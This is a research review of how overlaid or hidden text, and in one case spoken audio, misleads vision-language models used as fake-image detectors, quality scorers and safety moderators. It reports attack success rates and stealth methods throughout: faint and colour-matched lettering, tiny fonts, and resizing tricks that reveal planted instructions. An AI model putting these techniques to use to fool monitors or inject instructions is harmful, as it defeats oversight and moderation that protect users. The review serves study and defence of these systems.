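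Random words such as "piano basket" contain no information about authenticity, and the 38% of errors they corrected were almost entirely real photographs that Ivy had wrongly flagged. They changed 74% of these verdicts to "real", but only 2% of its verdicts on missed fakes to "fake". In the main results, random text likewise overturned 21.46% of Ivy's correct verdicts on fakes but only 0.19% of those on photographs. Apparently almost any text makes Ivy more likely to answer "real". The missed fakes are therefore a better test of whether the text's meaning matters, and the instruction corrected 48% of them, compared with 2% for random text.

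The detectors therefore follow the text whether or not it is correct. A correct "AI-generated" label would improve their accuracy, so a developer who tests a detector on correctly labeled images could overestimate how well it examines the pictures themselves.

### Scores for image quality

Quality judges typically score how well a generated image matches its prompt. Developers use these scores to compare image generators and as a reward signal when training new ones, which creates an incentive to inflate them.

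*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called FRAME to test whether changes to a picture could change a judge's verdict. It has 500 items, 100 each for people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. Each starts from an instruction, such as one for three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. The team altered some of the details before passing the instruction to the image generator DALL-E 3, so the picture might show four flamingos in a rainforest. This deliberately produced many pictures that matched the original instructions poorly, and human annotators gave the pictures an average of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5.

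Eight VLMs then scored each picture from 0 to 5 against the original instruction. The researchers tried brighter images, black borders, boxes around objects and several kinds of text. Writing the whole generation instruction on the picture was the most consistent method, raising the average score in all 40 combinations of judge and category. In the people category, the rise ranged from 4.5% to 39.1%. The largest rise in any category was 109.6%, for LLaVA-1.5-13B on animals. GPT-4.1 was among the least affected judges, with rises between 4.0% and 7.0%.

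A harsh judge starts from a low score, so the same change in points is a larger percentage for it than for a lenient judge. The table therefore shows the results for animals in points.

| Judge | Average score, clean | With the instruction written on the image | Rise in points | Rise in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 0.07 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
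| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 | 1.94 | 0.18 | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.12 | 2.24 | 0.12 | 5.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.83 | 1.74 | 0.91 | 109.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 2.81 | 3.74 | 0.93 | 33.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.17 | 4.56 | 1.39 | 43.9% |

The 109.6% increase is less than one point, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score rose by more points. All three LLaVA models scored the captioned animal images about a point or more higher, a serious error on a five-point scale. The other five judges' scores barely changed in this category. GPT-4o's scores changed more in other categories, and its average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 1.64.

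The smallest rises deserve some doubt because Hwang and colleagues tried the text in five positions for each judge and category and reported the one with the largest effect. The best of five attempts will usually beat the clean score by a little even if the text does nothing. They also didn't test random text, and the closest comparison was the phrase "Reference Image", which implies authority but doesn't repeat the instruction. On animals, this phrase raised GPT-4.1's average by 6.0%, slightly more than the instruction did, so the instruction's content may not have mattered there. The content clearly did matter for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose average rose by 26.6% with the phrase and 109.6% with the instruction.

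Overlaid text can also sway a judge that compares two pictures. The team generated a second picture for every item with the same settings and asked GPT-4.1-mini which of the two was better, running each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. In four of the five categories, the original pictures won no more often than the new ones. After the team wrote the instruction on the originals and changed nothing else, the originals won more often than the new ones in all four. On a leaderboard, this would reward whoever added the caption.

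Wang, Pang and colleagues got much smaller effects from a similar attack. They overlaid the instruction as translucent text on 750 DALL-E 3 images and tested six scoring methods, including the FRAME prompt. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, scores rose by less than one point out of 100 on all six. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller relative of FRAME's most susceptible judge, scores rose by 7.9 points on one method but only 0.9 with the FRAME prompt. Translucent text is harder to read, and the team did not choose the best of several positions. Their images were also better to begin with. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave them an average of 84.8 out of 100 with the FRAME prompt, which leaves less room for improvement than 0.83 out of 5. Overlaying the instruction probably raises scores most when the image fails to follow it.

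All eight FRAME judges are old. The GPT versions date from July 2024 to April 2025, and the open models are from the same period or earlier. The results show that this kind of inflation is possible, but they are poor evidence about the judges developers would choose today.

### Does reasoning help?

In the authenticity tests, overlaid text usually succeeded more often when models reasoned before answering. The ASR was higher in reasoning mode in 42 of 48 comparisons, which covered three models, four overlays, two directions and two collections. Six of the 42 increases, all in GLM, were smaller than one percentage point, but many of the others were large. For Qwen3.8 on Ivy-Fake images, reasoning raised the instruction's ASR from 49.53% to 82.20% on fakes and from 35.25% to 91.83% on photographs.

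Qwen3.8's verdicts were less stable in general when it reasoned, which accounts for some of the instruction's greater effect. Random text overturned 14.63% of its correct verdicts on fakes with reasoning and 4.66% without, but this ten-point increase is much smaller than the increase for the instruction. The model's use of the overlaid text as evidence may help explain the rest, since in some examples its written reasoning cites the text in support of its verdict. Lee and colleagues say they can't fully explain the difference.

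A judge with a higher ASR can still catch as many fakes if it recognises more of them without the attack. On GenImage, BusterX++ recognised 71% of clean fakes when it answered directly and 93.2% when it reasoned. Reasoning also nearly tripled the instruction's ASR, from 10.70% to 30.58%, but the detector still caught about 65% of all attacked fakes, against 63% without reasoning. On Ivy-Fake, Qwen3.8 had no comparable advantage to offset the attack. It caught about 26% of the fakes bearing the instruction when it answered directly and only 9% when it reasoned.

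Evidence from other judging tasks points the other way. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, asked 26 VLMs to score answers to questions about pictures. In one of their tests they wrote the question, or keywords from it, on the picture. This shouldn't affect the quality of an answer, so they measured how little the score moved. If y is the original score on a scale from 1 to 10 and ŷ is the new one, stability is the average of

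1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A judge that drops its rating from 8 to 7 gets 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a judge that doesn't change its rating gets 1. The benchmark ran six of the models both with and without reasoning, and five were steadier with it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.891 to 0.903 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.866 to 0.893.

These gains are small, and the measure treats a rise and a fall alike, but they run counter to the authenticity results. The most likely reason is the content of the text. A question written on a picture doesn't favour any particular score, so a model that thinks for longer is more likely to ignore it. The overlays in the authenticity study bore directly on the verdict, so a model looking for reasons would find one in the text. Earlier experiments by Lu, Yin and Huang, in which words relevant to the question caused most of the harm, also suggest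 this. FRAME's result falls between the two, since asking GPT-4.1-mini to work step by step barely changed the effect of the written instruction.

### Do larger models resist better?

Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 100 photographs and 100 fakes from Ivy-Fake. All three models reasoned before answering. Average accuracy on the clean images rose with size, from 70% to 74.5% to 84%. One of the two larger models also had the highest attack success rate (ASR) in six of the eight combinations of overlay and direction.

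The counts of surviving verdicts show a less clear pattern. The table gives the number of images in each set of 100 that the model judged correctly without overlaid text, and how many of those verdicts did not change when the text was added.

| | Fakes: 4B | Fakes: 9B | Fakes: 27B | Photographs: 4B | Photographs: 9B | Photographs: 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 66 | 88 | 90 | 83 | 80 |
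| Random text | 42 | 59 | 81 | 77 | 68 | 64 |
| Class label | 20 | 23 | 30 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| Instruction | 13 | 6 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| File path | 31 | 46 | 56 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Logo | 18 | 47 | 53 | 42 | 20 | 21 |

On photographs, the larger models did much worse under attack. On fakes, the largest model kept more correct verdicts than the smallest for every overlay except the instruction, where the two were about equal. An operator who mainly wants to stop fakes would still be better off with the 27B model, even though its ASR is higher for two of the overlays.

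Part of the loss on photographs may come from the 27B model's greater tendency to answer "fake". The 4B model called most clean images real, including half of the fakes, while the 27B model answered "fake" more often. That tendency would make it easier for text reading "fake" to change the verdict. It can't explain the whole loss, since random text turned only a few more photographs to "fake" in the 27B model than in the 4B model. With 100 images per class, a difference of a few images is weak evidence.

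FRAME found no consistent effect of model size either. Hwang and colleagues counted how many of 34 combinations of category and manipulation raised a judge's average score, and found 22 (64.71%) for GPT-4o-mini and 23 (67.65%) for the larger GPT-4o. For the written instruction, GPT-4o had the larger percentage rise in four of the five categories, but GPT-4o-mini had the larger rise in points in three. In *MM-JudgeBias*, stability scores for text on the image rose from 0.767 to 0.853 between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but fell slightly from 0.814 to 0.804 between the 8B and 30B versions of InternVL3.5.

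### Does better reading increase exposure?

More capable models might do worse because they are better at reading and following instructions. Overlaid text can only mislead a judge that reads it and connects it with the question, so these skills should increase exposure. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) supports this explanation with tests that paired multiple-choice questions about pictures with text favouring a wrong option. Larger models were more accurate when the text was faithful or absent, but they were not consistently better at resisting misleading text. The paper suggests that they may accept plausible written evidence more readily.

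The smaller Qwen3.5 models fit this account well. Between 4B and 9B, the ASR of the class label on photographs rose from 57% to 90%, while that of random text rose only from 14% to 18%. The larger model was mostly reacting to the meaning of the words and not to the clutter. The pattern does not hold between 9B and 27B, where the ASR rose in five combinations and fell in three.

The most capable judges aren't the easiest to mislead, although the explanation also predicts that they should be. On Ivy-Fake fakes, the instruction worked less often against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 than against Ivy, Veritas++ or Qwen3.8 in reasoning mode. In FRAME, the LLaVA models' judgments shifted most. A judge has to be able to read text to be fooled by it, but nearly every current VLM can read a line of clear type. Among those that can, how easily a model is fooled seems to depend on how it weighs the text, and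 that is probably determined more by its training than by its size.

The newest quality judges give some reason for optimism, because overlaid text lowered their scores in one test instead of raising them. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and an older judge built on GPT-4o. The judges rated edited pictures from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, for the quality of the edit and for preserving other details. When the researchers placed a prominent word from the editing instruction across the top of the picture, all five judges gave lower scores on all three ratings. Scores for edit quality fell by 0.55 to 1.07 points.

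The caption most similar to the FRAME attack repeated the editing instruction. It raised the GPT-4o-based judge's average rating for instruction following by 0.39 points. The four newer judges' average ratings changed by 0.00 to 0.19 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest of these changes, but its individual ratings typically changed by more than a point even when the researchers only re-encoded the image. The phrase "Reference Image", which FRAME also used, mostly lowered scores slightly.

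Huang and colleagues point out that FRAME did not check whether its changes harmed the pictures. This is less of a problem for the written instruction, because lettering that spoils a picture should lower its score, so a rise is an error either way. It is more of a problem for their own results, in which the added word lowered scores. Their human annotators agreed that the word left the requested edit intact, but a judge could reasonably mark an image down for lettering nobody asked for, so the lower scores may reflect good judging rather than bias.

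Text can still sway the newer judges. When the researchers added a note to the prompt saying that earlier reviewers had rated the edit highly, all five judges raised all three ratings, by 0.21 to 0.69 points. Unlike a repeated instruction, the note gave the judges a reason for a higher score. However, an attacker who controls only the image can't write in the prompt, and the study did not test the same note inside the image.

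Recent models are also vulnerable outside image judging. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading speech and on-screen text to videos and asked models questions about them. On one benchmark, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 9.53% to 43.41%. Speech may account for part of that increase, so the result can't be compared directly with the single line of text on a photograph. But both attacks used words that pointed to a particular wrong answer, while the caption that barely changed the newest quality judges' verdicts only repeated an instruction they already had.

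## Can overlaid text make an unsafe image pass as safe?

Evidence on whether overlaid text can make an unsafe image pass as safe is so far thin and mixed. Written labels often change verdicts on whether a photograph is real, but in the most direct experiment on safety, harmless text over unsafe pictures barely changed the scores. In another experiment, a spoken assurance that a video was safe, together with an instruction to say so, made a weak moderator miss most of the harmful videos it would otherwise have caught.

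### Harmless descriptions on unsafe pictures

Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this directly with the same translucent overlay they had used on quality judges. They placed a description of a harmless scene over each of 1,750 unsafe images, 750 from the HADES benchmark and 1,000 from another, T2I-RiskyPrompt. They chose the descriptions at random, so the text was usually unrelated to the image.

Two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored the HADES images with five methods. Each method gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. Single uses the token probability for one question about harmful content, and Ensemble combines the token probabilities for several general questions about safety. CLUE splits the rules into preconditions. In the other two methods, the model writes a rating in response to either a short prompt (Brief) or a policy prompt in the style of LLaVAGuard,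 a guard model for images.

The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average scores on HADES changed by. The team also tried a second text, an explicit statement that the image contained nothing harmful. The last two columns are for image changes that add no text.

| Method | Clean score | Scene description | Claim of harmlessness | Random noise | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
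| Ensemble | 32.1 | −6.2 | −8.1 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Single | 46.5 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| CLUE | 81.8 | −1.6 | −2.1 | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| Brief | 27.9 | +3.7 | +4.9 | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| LLaVAGuard-style | 11.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +5.5 |

The scene description lowered four of the five scores, whereas an attacker would want to raise them. It raised the fifth, Brief, by 3.7 points, but noise and boxes raised that score more, so the increase probably had little to do with the meaning of the text. The scores depended far more on the method than on the overlay. The same model gave the same unsafe images an average score of 82 with CLUE and 11 with the LLaVAGuard-style policy.

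The other results are similar. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +2.2 points, and on T2I-RiskyPrompt from −2.9 to +0.4. Overall, the scene description raised the score in only four of 15 comparisons. In three of those four, a change to the image without words raised it more. In the fourth, the description raised it by 1.1 points, while blurring the image raised it by 0.8.

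Even with CLUE, where one wrong "No" is enough to pass an image as safe, the overlay lowered the safety score by 1.6 to 2.4 points in all three tests. A description of a different scene is irrelevant to whether, for example, a visible injury is bloody, so it should not change the model's answer.

Wang, Pang and colleagues nevertheless write that the overlay deceives judges into treating the presence of text as a sign that the image matches the prompt well or is safe. Their tables support the claim about matching, since the overlay raised 11 of 12 quality scores, but not the claim about safety. They also present attention maps in which the model's attention is concentrated on the overlaid words, but the maps come from a quality test. In that test, the text repeated the description that the picture was supposed to match, so it was directly relevant to the score.

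An attack can work on some pictures without changing the average score. If the text raised the scores of one picture in ten by 40 points and lowered the scores of four in ten by 10 points, the average would stay the same, but an attacker with many unsafe pictures might still get some of them rated safe. The team doesn't report how many verdicts changed, so we can't rule this out. The judges also aren't robust in general, since pixel changes that the team computed from a model's weights raised some safety scores by more than 50 points.

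### Why reassurance might fail

The scene descriptions resemble the random words in the authenticity study, which changed far fewer verdicts than labels or instructions did. Text seems to need some connection with the picture or the question. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, measured this connection for an open version of CLIP by overlaying single words on 30,940 photographs that the model classified correctly and comparing each word's vector with the original photograph's. The more similar the two were, the more often the word caused a mistake. Choosing words by similarity raised the attack success rate by 21% over choosing them at random.

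That study attacked object recognition, where a word for a similar object is an obvious choice of overlaid text. The closest equivalent for a safety judge would be a caption that fits the picture and gives an innocent explanation of what it shows, rather than a description of an unrelated scene.

Relevance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the claim of harmlessness was relevant and did no better. Wang, Pang and colleagues write that such wording universally made their attacks less effective, and suggest that it triggers the model's internal guardrails. For the overlay, their table doesn't support this. The claim raised the Brief score by 4.9 points, more than the scene description did. In every row, the scores for the two texts differ by less than two points, which is too little to show that the model treated the claim as suspicious.

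Another possible reason is that judging safety differs from judging authenticity. Authenticity is a property of the whole picture, and a one-word label can assert it. Safety rules typically forbid any harmful content, and adding a reassuring sentence leaves the weapon or blood in the picture. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which guard models tended to reject a whole request if either the picture or the typed text was clearly unsafe, even when the other was harmless. Reassuring text would have little effect on a judge that works this way.

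It would give much more weight to alarming text, and some evidence suggests that VLMs do. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined when ten VLMs refuse a request. When the typed request was neutral, the models refused images of harmful written text 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and harmful pictures 10% to 93% of the time. The study measured assistants' refusals, not judges' verdicts, but the results make it unlikely that VLMs simply overlook words when a decision concerns safety. Text may push a model towards "unsafe" more easily than towards "safe".

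Better-chosen text might still make an unsafe image pass as safe. Wang, Pang and colleagues did not test instructions in their safety tests, although instructions got many fakes past the authenticity judges. They also did not test text that misstates the policy, such as by claiming that an exception applies. The general models in their safety tests had seven billion parameters and are now old. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only in their quality tests, and only against pixel changes.

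### A spoken claim that a video is safe

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested a command to a moderator, but in speech rather than text. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts video with sound, to label videos as harmful or harmless. The videos came from MetaHarm, a collection of YouTube videos whose harms include physical danger, harassment and addictive content. They mixed synthetic speech into the soundtrack and left the picture unchanged. The speech was either three reassuring words or a sentence that called the video safe and told the model which label to return. They also ran the test on harmful images from the I2P collection, which they showed as still videos.

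| | Flagged as harmful, no added speech | With reassuring words | With claim and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful MetaHarm videos | 26.16% | 20.41% | 8.04% |
| Harmful I2P images | 35.56% | 31.19% | 13.51% |

The model flagged about 262 of every 1,000 harmful MetaHarm videos without the added speech and 80 with the full sentence. Adding the sentence therefore reversed at least 69% of the model's correct verdicts. The same calculation gives at least 62% for I2P.

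A moderator that misses nearly three-quarters of harmful videos would be of little use even if nobody attacked it. The low baseline also makes the result less surprising, because this model evidently detected few signs of harm in most of the videos, so the added words had more influence on its judgment.

The sentence also made the model less likely to flag harmless MetaHarm videos. It apparently moved answers towards "harmless" in general rather than hiding anything specific to the harmful videos. This still helps an attacker, who only cares about the verdict.

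The full sentence combines a claim with a command. The reassuring words, which contain no command, reduced the share of flagged items by about a fifth on MetaHarm and an eighth on I2P. The full sentence reduced it far more, but it also makes a fuller and clearer claim, so the command may not explain the whole difference.

Other results from Chen and Ghadiyaram show that a more detailed false claim can mislead a model much more often. They added speech to the videos in WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, and measured how often Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose a particular wrong answer. It did so 17.06% of the time with random speech, 23.16% when the voice gave only the letter of the wrong option, 64.03% when the voice recited the option's content, and 81.82% when the voice read a short phrase that another model had written to make the option seem right. If safety judges respond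 the same way, the abstract claim that Wang, Pang and colleagues wrote over their images was probably a weak form of the attack.

An attack may also work better when the added content is more noticeable. In a separate run on WorldSense, the model gave the attacker's answer 18.3% of the time with the added speech muted, 21.9% at a volume where listeners usually failed to notice it, and 54.7% at the volume used in the main experiments. Translucent text might likewise be less effective because it is less noticeable.

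### Would the same words work on screen?

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested on-screen text only on tasks other than moderation, where they compared it with speech, using the same wrong answer for both. MMA-Bench tests whether a model can name what it sees or hears in a video, and WorldSense has harder questions that usually require some reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the ASR for speech, then for on-screen text. ASR here is the share of all attacked items on which the model chose the attacker's answer.

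| Model | MMA-Bench, what is seen | MMA-Bench, what is heard | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 24.27% / 50.34% | 34.93% / 46.17% | 60.57% / 73.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.43% / 5.80% | 6.23% / 10.23% | 48.33% / 49.82% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.76% / 2.60% | 6.69% / 12.21% | 43.41% / 56.72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15% / 1.53% | 1.67% / 2.60% | 32.18% / 41.01% |

On-screen text worked more often than speech in all 12 comparisons. The 43.41% attack success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash came from speech alone, and text did better. Part of each WorldSense figure is chance, because the four models gave the attacker's answer about 10% to 18% of the time without an attack.

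Another experiment combined text with speech. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had to choose a robot's task from camera images and a spoken instruction. Competing speech alone made it choose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials, and adding matching text to one of the camera images raised this to 140. An unrelated sentence, spoken and written in the same way, did not reduce the number of correct choices.

A written version of the safety claim would therefore probably mislead Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at least as well as the spoken one. The effect on a better judge is harder to predict. Added text almost never made Gemini 3.1 Pro misname what it saw, but the model followed the text on 41% of WorldSense questions. Without an attack, it was right 97% of the time on the naming task and 67% on WorldSense. A strong judge might similarly dismiss a false caption on a picture of obvious violence but accept one on an image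 whose harm depends on interpretation, such as a dangerous stunt or a staged fight.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B changed most of its correct verdicts after a spoken assurance, but the average scores of the related Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly moved after a written one. The speech included a command and played throughout the clip, while the text was translucent and contained only a claim. The tasks and images also differed, so the two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

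### Judging the reply instead of the request

An attacker who controls only the image has less influence when the judge is assessing something other than the image, such as the assistant's response. Chi and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful conversations that each included an image, using pixel changes computed from the weights of Llama Guard 3 Vision. When the model judged the user's prompt, small changes raised the share of harmful items it passed as safe from 21% to 70%. When it judged the assistant's response, changes of the same size raised the share from 6% to 22%. Even with no limit on how much the pixels could change, only 27% of harmful responses passed.

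The reason is that a harmful response is usually recognisable from its own words, and changing the image doesn't change those words. A second experiment, on 100 conversations without images, supports this explanation. Chi and colleagues added a computed string of characters to the text. Adding it to the user's prompt raised the share of harmful responses that passed from 16% to 30%, and adding it to the response itself raised the share to 75%. This suggests that the model was not especially robust when judging responses, but that the attacker usually couldn't change the text it was judging.

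These attacks are close to a worst case because the attacker has the model's weights and knows the response in advance, but they don't test readable words. The explanation should still apply to a caption, which changes the picture but not the reply. The protection would be weaker for replies that make sense only with the picture. If an assistant tells a user that a mushroom is safe to eat, the judge has to identify the mushroom, and a false label could cause it to make a mistake.

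Chi and colleagues recommend that operators check both the prompt and the response. This doesn't help a platform that moderates uploaded pictures, because there is no response to check.

### Trained guard models and hateful memes

Direct tests of reassuring text on models trained to judge safety seem very rare. Wang, Pang and colleagues ran one on HADES with two such models, PerspectiveVision and LLaVA-Reward. The overlay lowered PerspectiveVision's average safety score from 26.5 to 26.4 and LLaVA-Reward's from 34.8 to 33.5. Random noise raised the two scores by 2.9 and 1.9 points. The results suggest that unrelated text does not fool trained judges either, but they leave open whether a relevant claim or a command would.

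Benchmarks for guard models mostly cover other attacks. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembles about 184,000 items from 37 sources and tests 15 models that judge text, images, sound and video. More than half the items are attacks, but the image attacks it names put a harmful request into the picture, so the judge should catch the text itself. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also studies harmful text, disguised so that moderators miss it. A guard model could do well against both kinds of attack and still be misled by text that falsely describes an unsafe image as safe.

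*Omni-UBench* tests whether phrases that often accompany attacks cause false alarms. Wang, Chen and colleagues paired such phrases, for example a request to carry out an activity named at the bottom of the image, with ordinary harmless pictures. They report that existing guard models are substantially over-sensitive to them. The phrases were in the prompt and not in the image, but a command written on an unsafe picture could backfire in the same way, by making the guard model more suspicious.

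Hateful memes are harder to test because an added line can change their meaning. A comment that condemns the original caption might turn the meme into criticism, and then a verdict of "not hateful" would be correct. A fair experiment would need people to confirm that each altered meme was still hateful.

The closest existing work, *Labels or Input?* (2025), changes memes for a different purpose. It produced 2,479 neutral versions of memes from Facebook's hateful memes dataset to check whether models rely on accidental associations between words and pictures. Because the altered memes are harmless, they can be used to test whether a model wrongly flags harmless memes, but not whether it misses hateful ones.

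*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examined the reasons VLMs gave for their verdicts on memes, lists over-sensitivity to keywords among their errors. A judge that reacts to single words would probably still flag a slur surrounded by reassuring text. It would probably also wrongly flag a post that quotes the slur to condemn it.

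## What happens when people and judges read different text in the same image?

A person who checked the images would have noticed most of the overlays described so far. An attacker who expects such a check needs words that the person overlooks but the judge still reads. Someone who wants to publish a slur or advertise an illegal website needs words that people can read but the judge misses.

### Faint text

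Text opacity is the share of each pixel's colour that comes from the lettering rather than from the picture behind it. If the lettering has brightness t and the background has brightness b, both from 0 (black) to 255 (white), then text with opacity a has the brightness

p = a·t + (1 − a)·b

The contrast, p − b, therefore equals a·(t − b). Black text on a light grey background of 200 is 190 levels darker than its surroundings at 95% opacity, but 10 levels darker at 5%. Whether a person notices a 10-level difference depends on the screen, the lighting and how carefully they look, but the model's input always contains the exact pixel values.

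Lee and colleagues used 95% opacity in their main tests. They also varied the opacity on 100 photographs and 100 fakes that both Ivy and Veritas++ judged correctly without added text. The table gives the ASR averaged over the two detectors, both directions and all four overlays (label, instruction, file path and logo).

| Opacity | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 12.5% | 24.4% | 30.4% | 33.4% | 34.1% | 34.3% |

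Text at 60% opacity worked almost as well as nearly solid text, and even at 20% opacity the attack kept about 70% of its effect. At 5% opacity, the attack success rate was 10% against one detector and 15% against the other.

It isn't clear that the detectors read the text at 5% opacity. In the main tests, random words at full strength overturned about 11% of Ivy's correct verdicts and 14% of Veritas++'s, averaged over the two directions. Faint random words would presumably overturn fewer, but the opacity experiment didn't include any.

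In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the colour of the text to the background. They put an instruction on everyday photographs and sent each one to GPT-4-turbo without a typed question. The instruction told the model to output a fixed string instead of describing the scene, so success means the model took the text as a command. When the text was 20 levels brighter than the average colour of the area behind it, 64% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 52% at 15 levels and 18% at zero difference.

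Text with an offset of zero is still slightly visible because the pixels of a real surface vary around their average, so letters in one flat colour stand out a little. This probably explains the remaining 18% success rate. When the team matched the colour more closely, success peaked at 25% when they matched each character to its own background and at 10% when they matched each pixel. Success also depended on the wording, and a different version of the instruction succeeded only 41% of the time at the 20-level offset.

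A third way to keep text faint is to limit how much any pixel can change. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, did this with 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Without an attack, Llava-Next-72B, an open model, chose the correct breed from four options 91% of the time. Zhu then added an instruction to name a particular wrong breed. The table shows the percentage of all 500 images for which the model named that breed.

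| Largest change to any colour value, of 255 | Instruction written once | Best result with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.6% | 37.6% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| 32 | 69.4% | 76.6% |

Without the attack, the model would have picked any given wrong breed about 3% of the time, so the attack had a large effect even under the strictest limit. But these are the best results from five font sizes, and a typical attempt would do worse.

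Black or white text at 5% opacity changes a pixel by at most 13 levels, which is between Zhu's two lower limits. Zhu's attack worked considerably better in that range than Lee and colleagues' did. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Zhu also placed the text where the background was most even, so there was little texture to obscure the faint letters.

A model can read instructions in an image without following them. In a preliminary test, Zhu put clearly visible instructions on a picture of a tiger. Every model tested could report what the text said, but the smaller ones did not follow it.

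None of these studies tested whether people notice the text. Nagaraja and colleagues call their text nearly invisible, and Zhu says the text in one example is very hard to spot, but they all knew where to look. The evidence that models can read faint text is therefore better than the evidence that people miss it. In all three studies, the attacks also succeeded less often as the text got fainter, so an attacker has to give up some reliability to hide the text.

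### Small text

Attackers can also make the text less noticeable by using small letters. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 22.7% when the font size was 2% of the image's shorter side, 32.4% at 4%, and 34.3% at the 6% they used elsewhere. If the shorter side is 1,000 pixels, 2% is 20 pixels, which a person can still read easily.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested much smaller text in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images of black text on white and told four VLMs to follow the instructions in the image. They counted any useful help as a success. The test measures whether assistants comply, not how judges reach verdicts. However, the requests were the same at every font size, so the changes within each column mostly reflect legibility.

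| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

Success rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levelled off. Once a model can read the words, making them bigger adds little.

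The team also looked for a measure of legibility that doesn't require running the attack. They used two embedding models, which, like CLIP, convert images and typed text into comparable vectors. After scaling both vectors to length 1, they computed the distance between the image of a request and the same request as typed text:

d = ‖v_image − v_text‖ = √(2 − 2·cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the vectors, so a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity. With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28, so cosine similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), depending on the embedding model and the VLM.

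The smallest sizes account for much of this correlation. Between 10 and 28 pixels, the distance kept falling, from 1.192 to 1.090, while success against Claude dipped from 21.6% to 18.0%. The distance can help identify text that is too small to read, but it is of little use for predicting how well an attack will work once the text is readable.

Blur affected attack success far more than contrast did. Halving the contrast of 20-pixel text changed success by about three percentage points at most, while heavy blur cut it from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral. Black text on white has much more contrast than it needs to be readable. This fits the opacity results, where the first large reductions also had very little effect on success.

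### The image the model receives

Whether a judge can read text in an image depends on the font size after the system has prepared the image. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) notes that VLMs typically resize an image to a fixed size, such as 224 or 336 pixels on each side, or cut a larger image into tiles. A 12-pixel letter on a screenshot 2,048 pixels wide would be about 2 pixels high if the screenshot were shrunk to 336 pixels wide, but might keep its full size with tiles. A person who checks the original file may therefore see text that the judge never receives.

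Shrinking can also make text appear. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of pixels in the large one, and some resizing methods give a few of those pixels most of the weight. An attacker can alter only the heavily weighted pixels, so that the original looks ordinary but the small version contains words. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini command-line tool and several other products, where instructions that appeared only after resizing led to the theft of user data. SecurityWeek points out that command-line tools in particular may not display the resized image, so the user may have no chance to notice the text.

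These demonstrations show that the attack is possible in real products, but not how often it works. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect. They used an image generator to form words from the light and dark areas of busy scenes, such as dense foliage, then asked four commercial VLMs to describe each picture and report any text in it. An attack counted as a success only if the model did not report the hidden words at 512 × 512 pixels but did after the image was shrunk.

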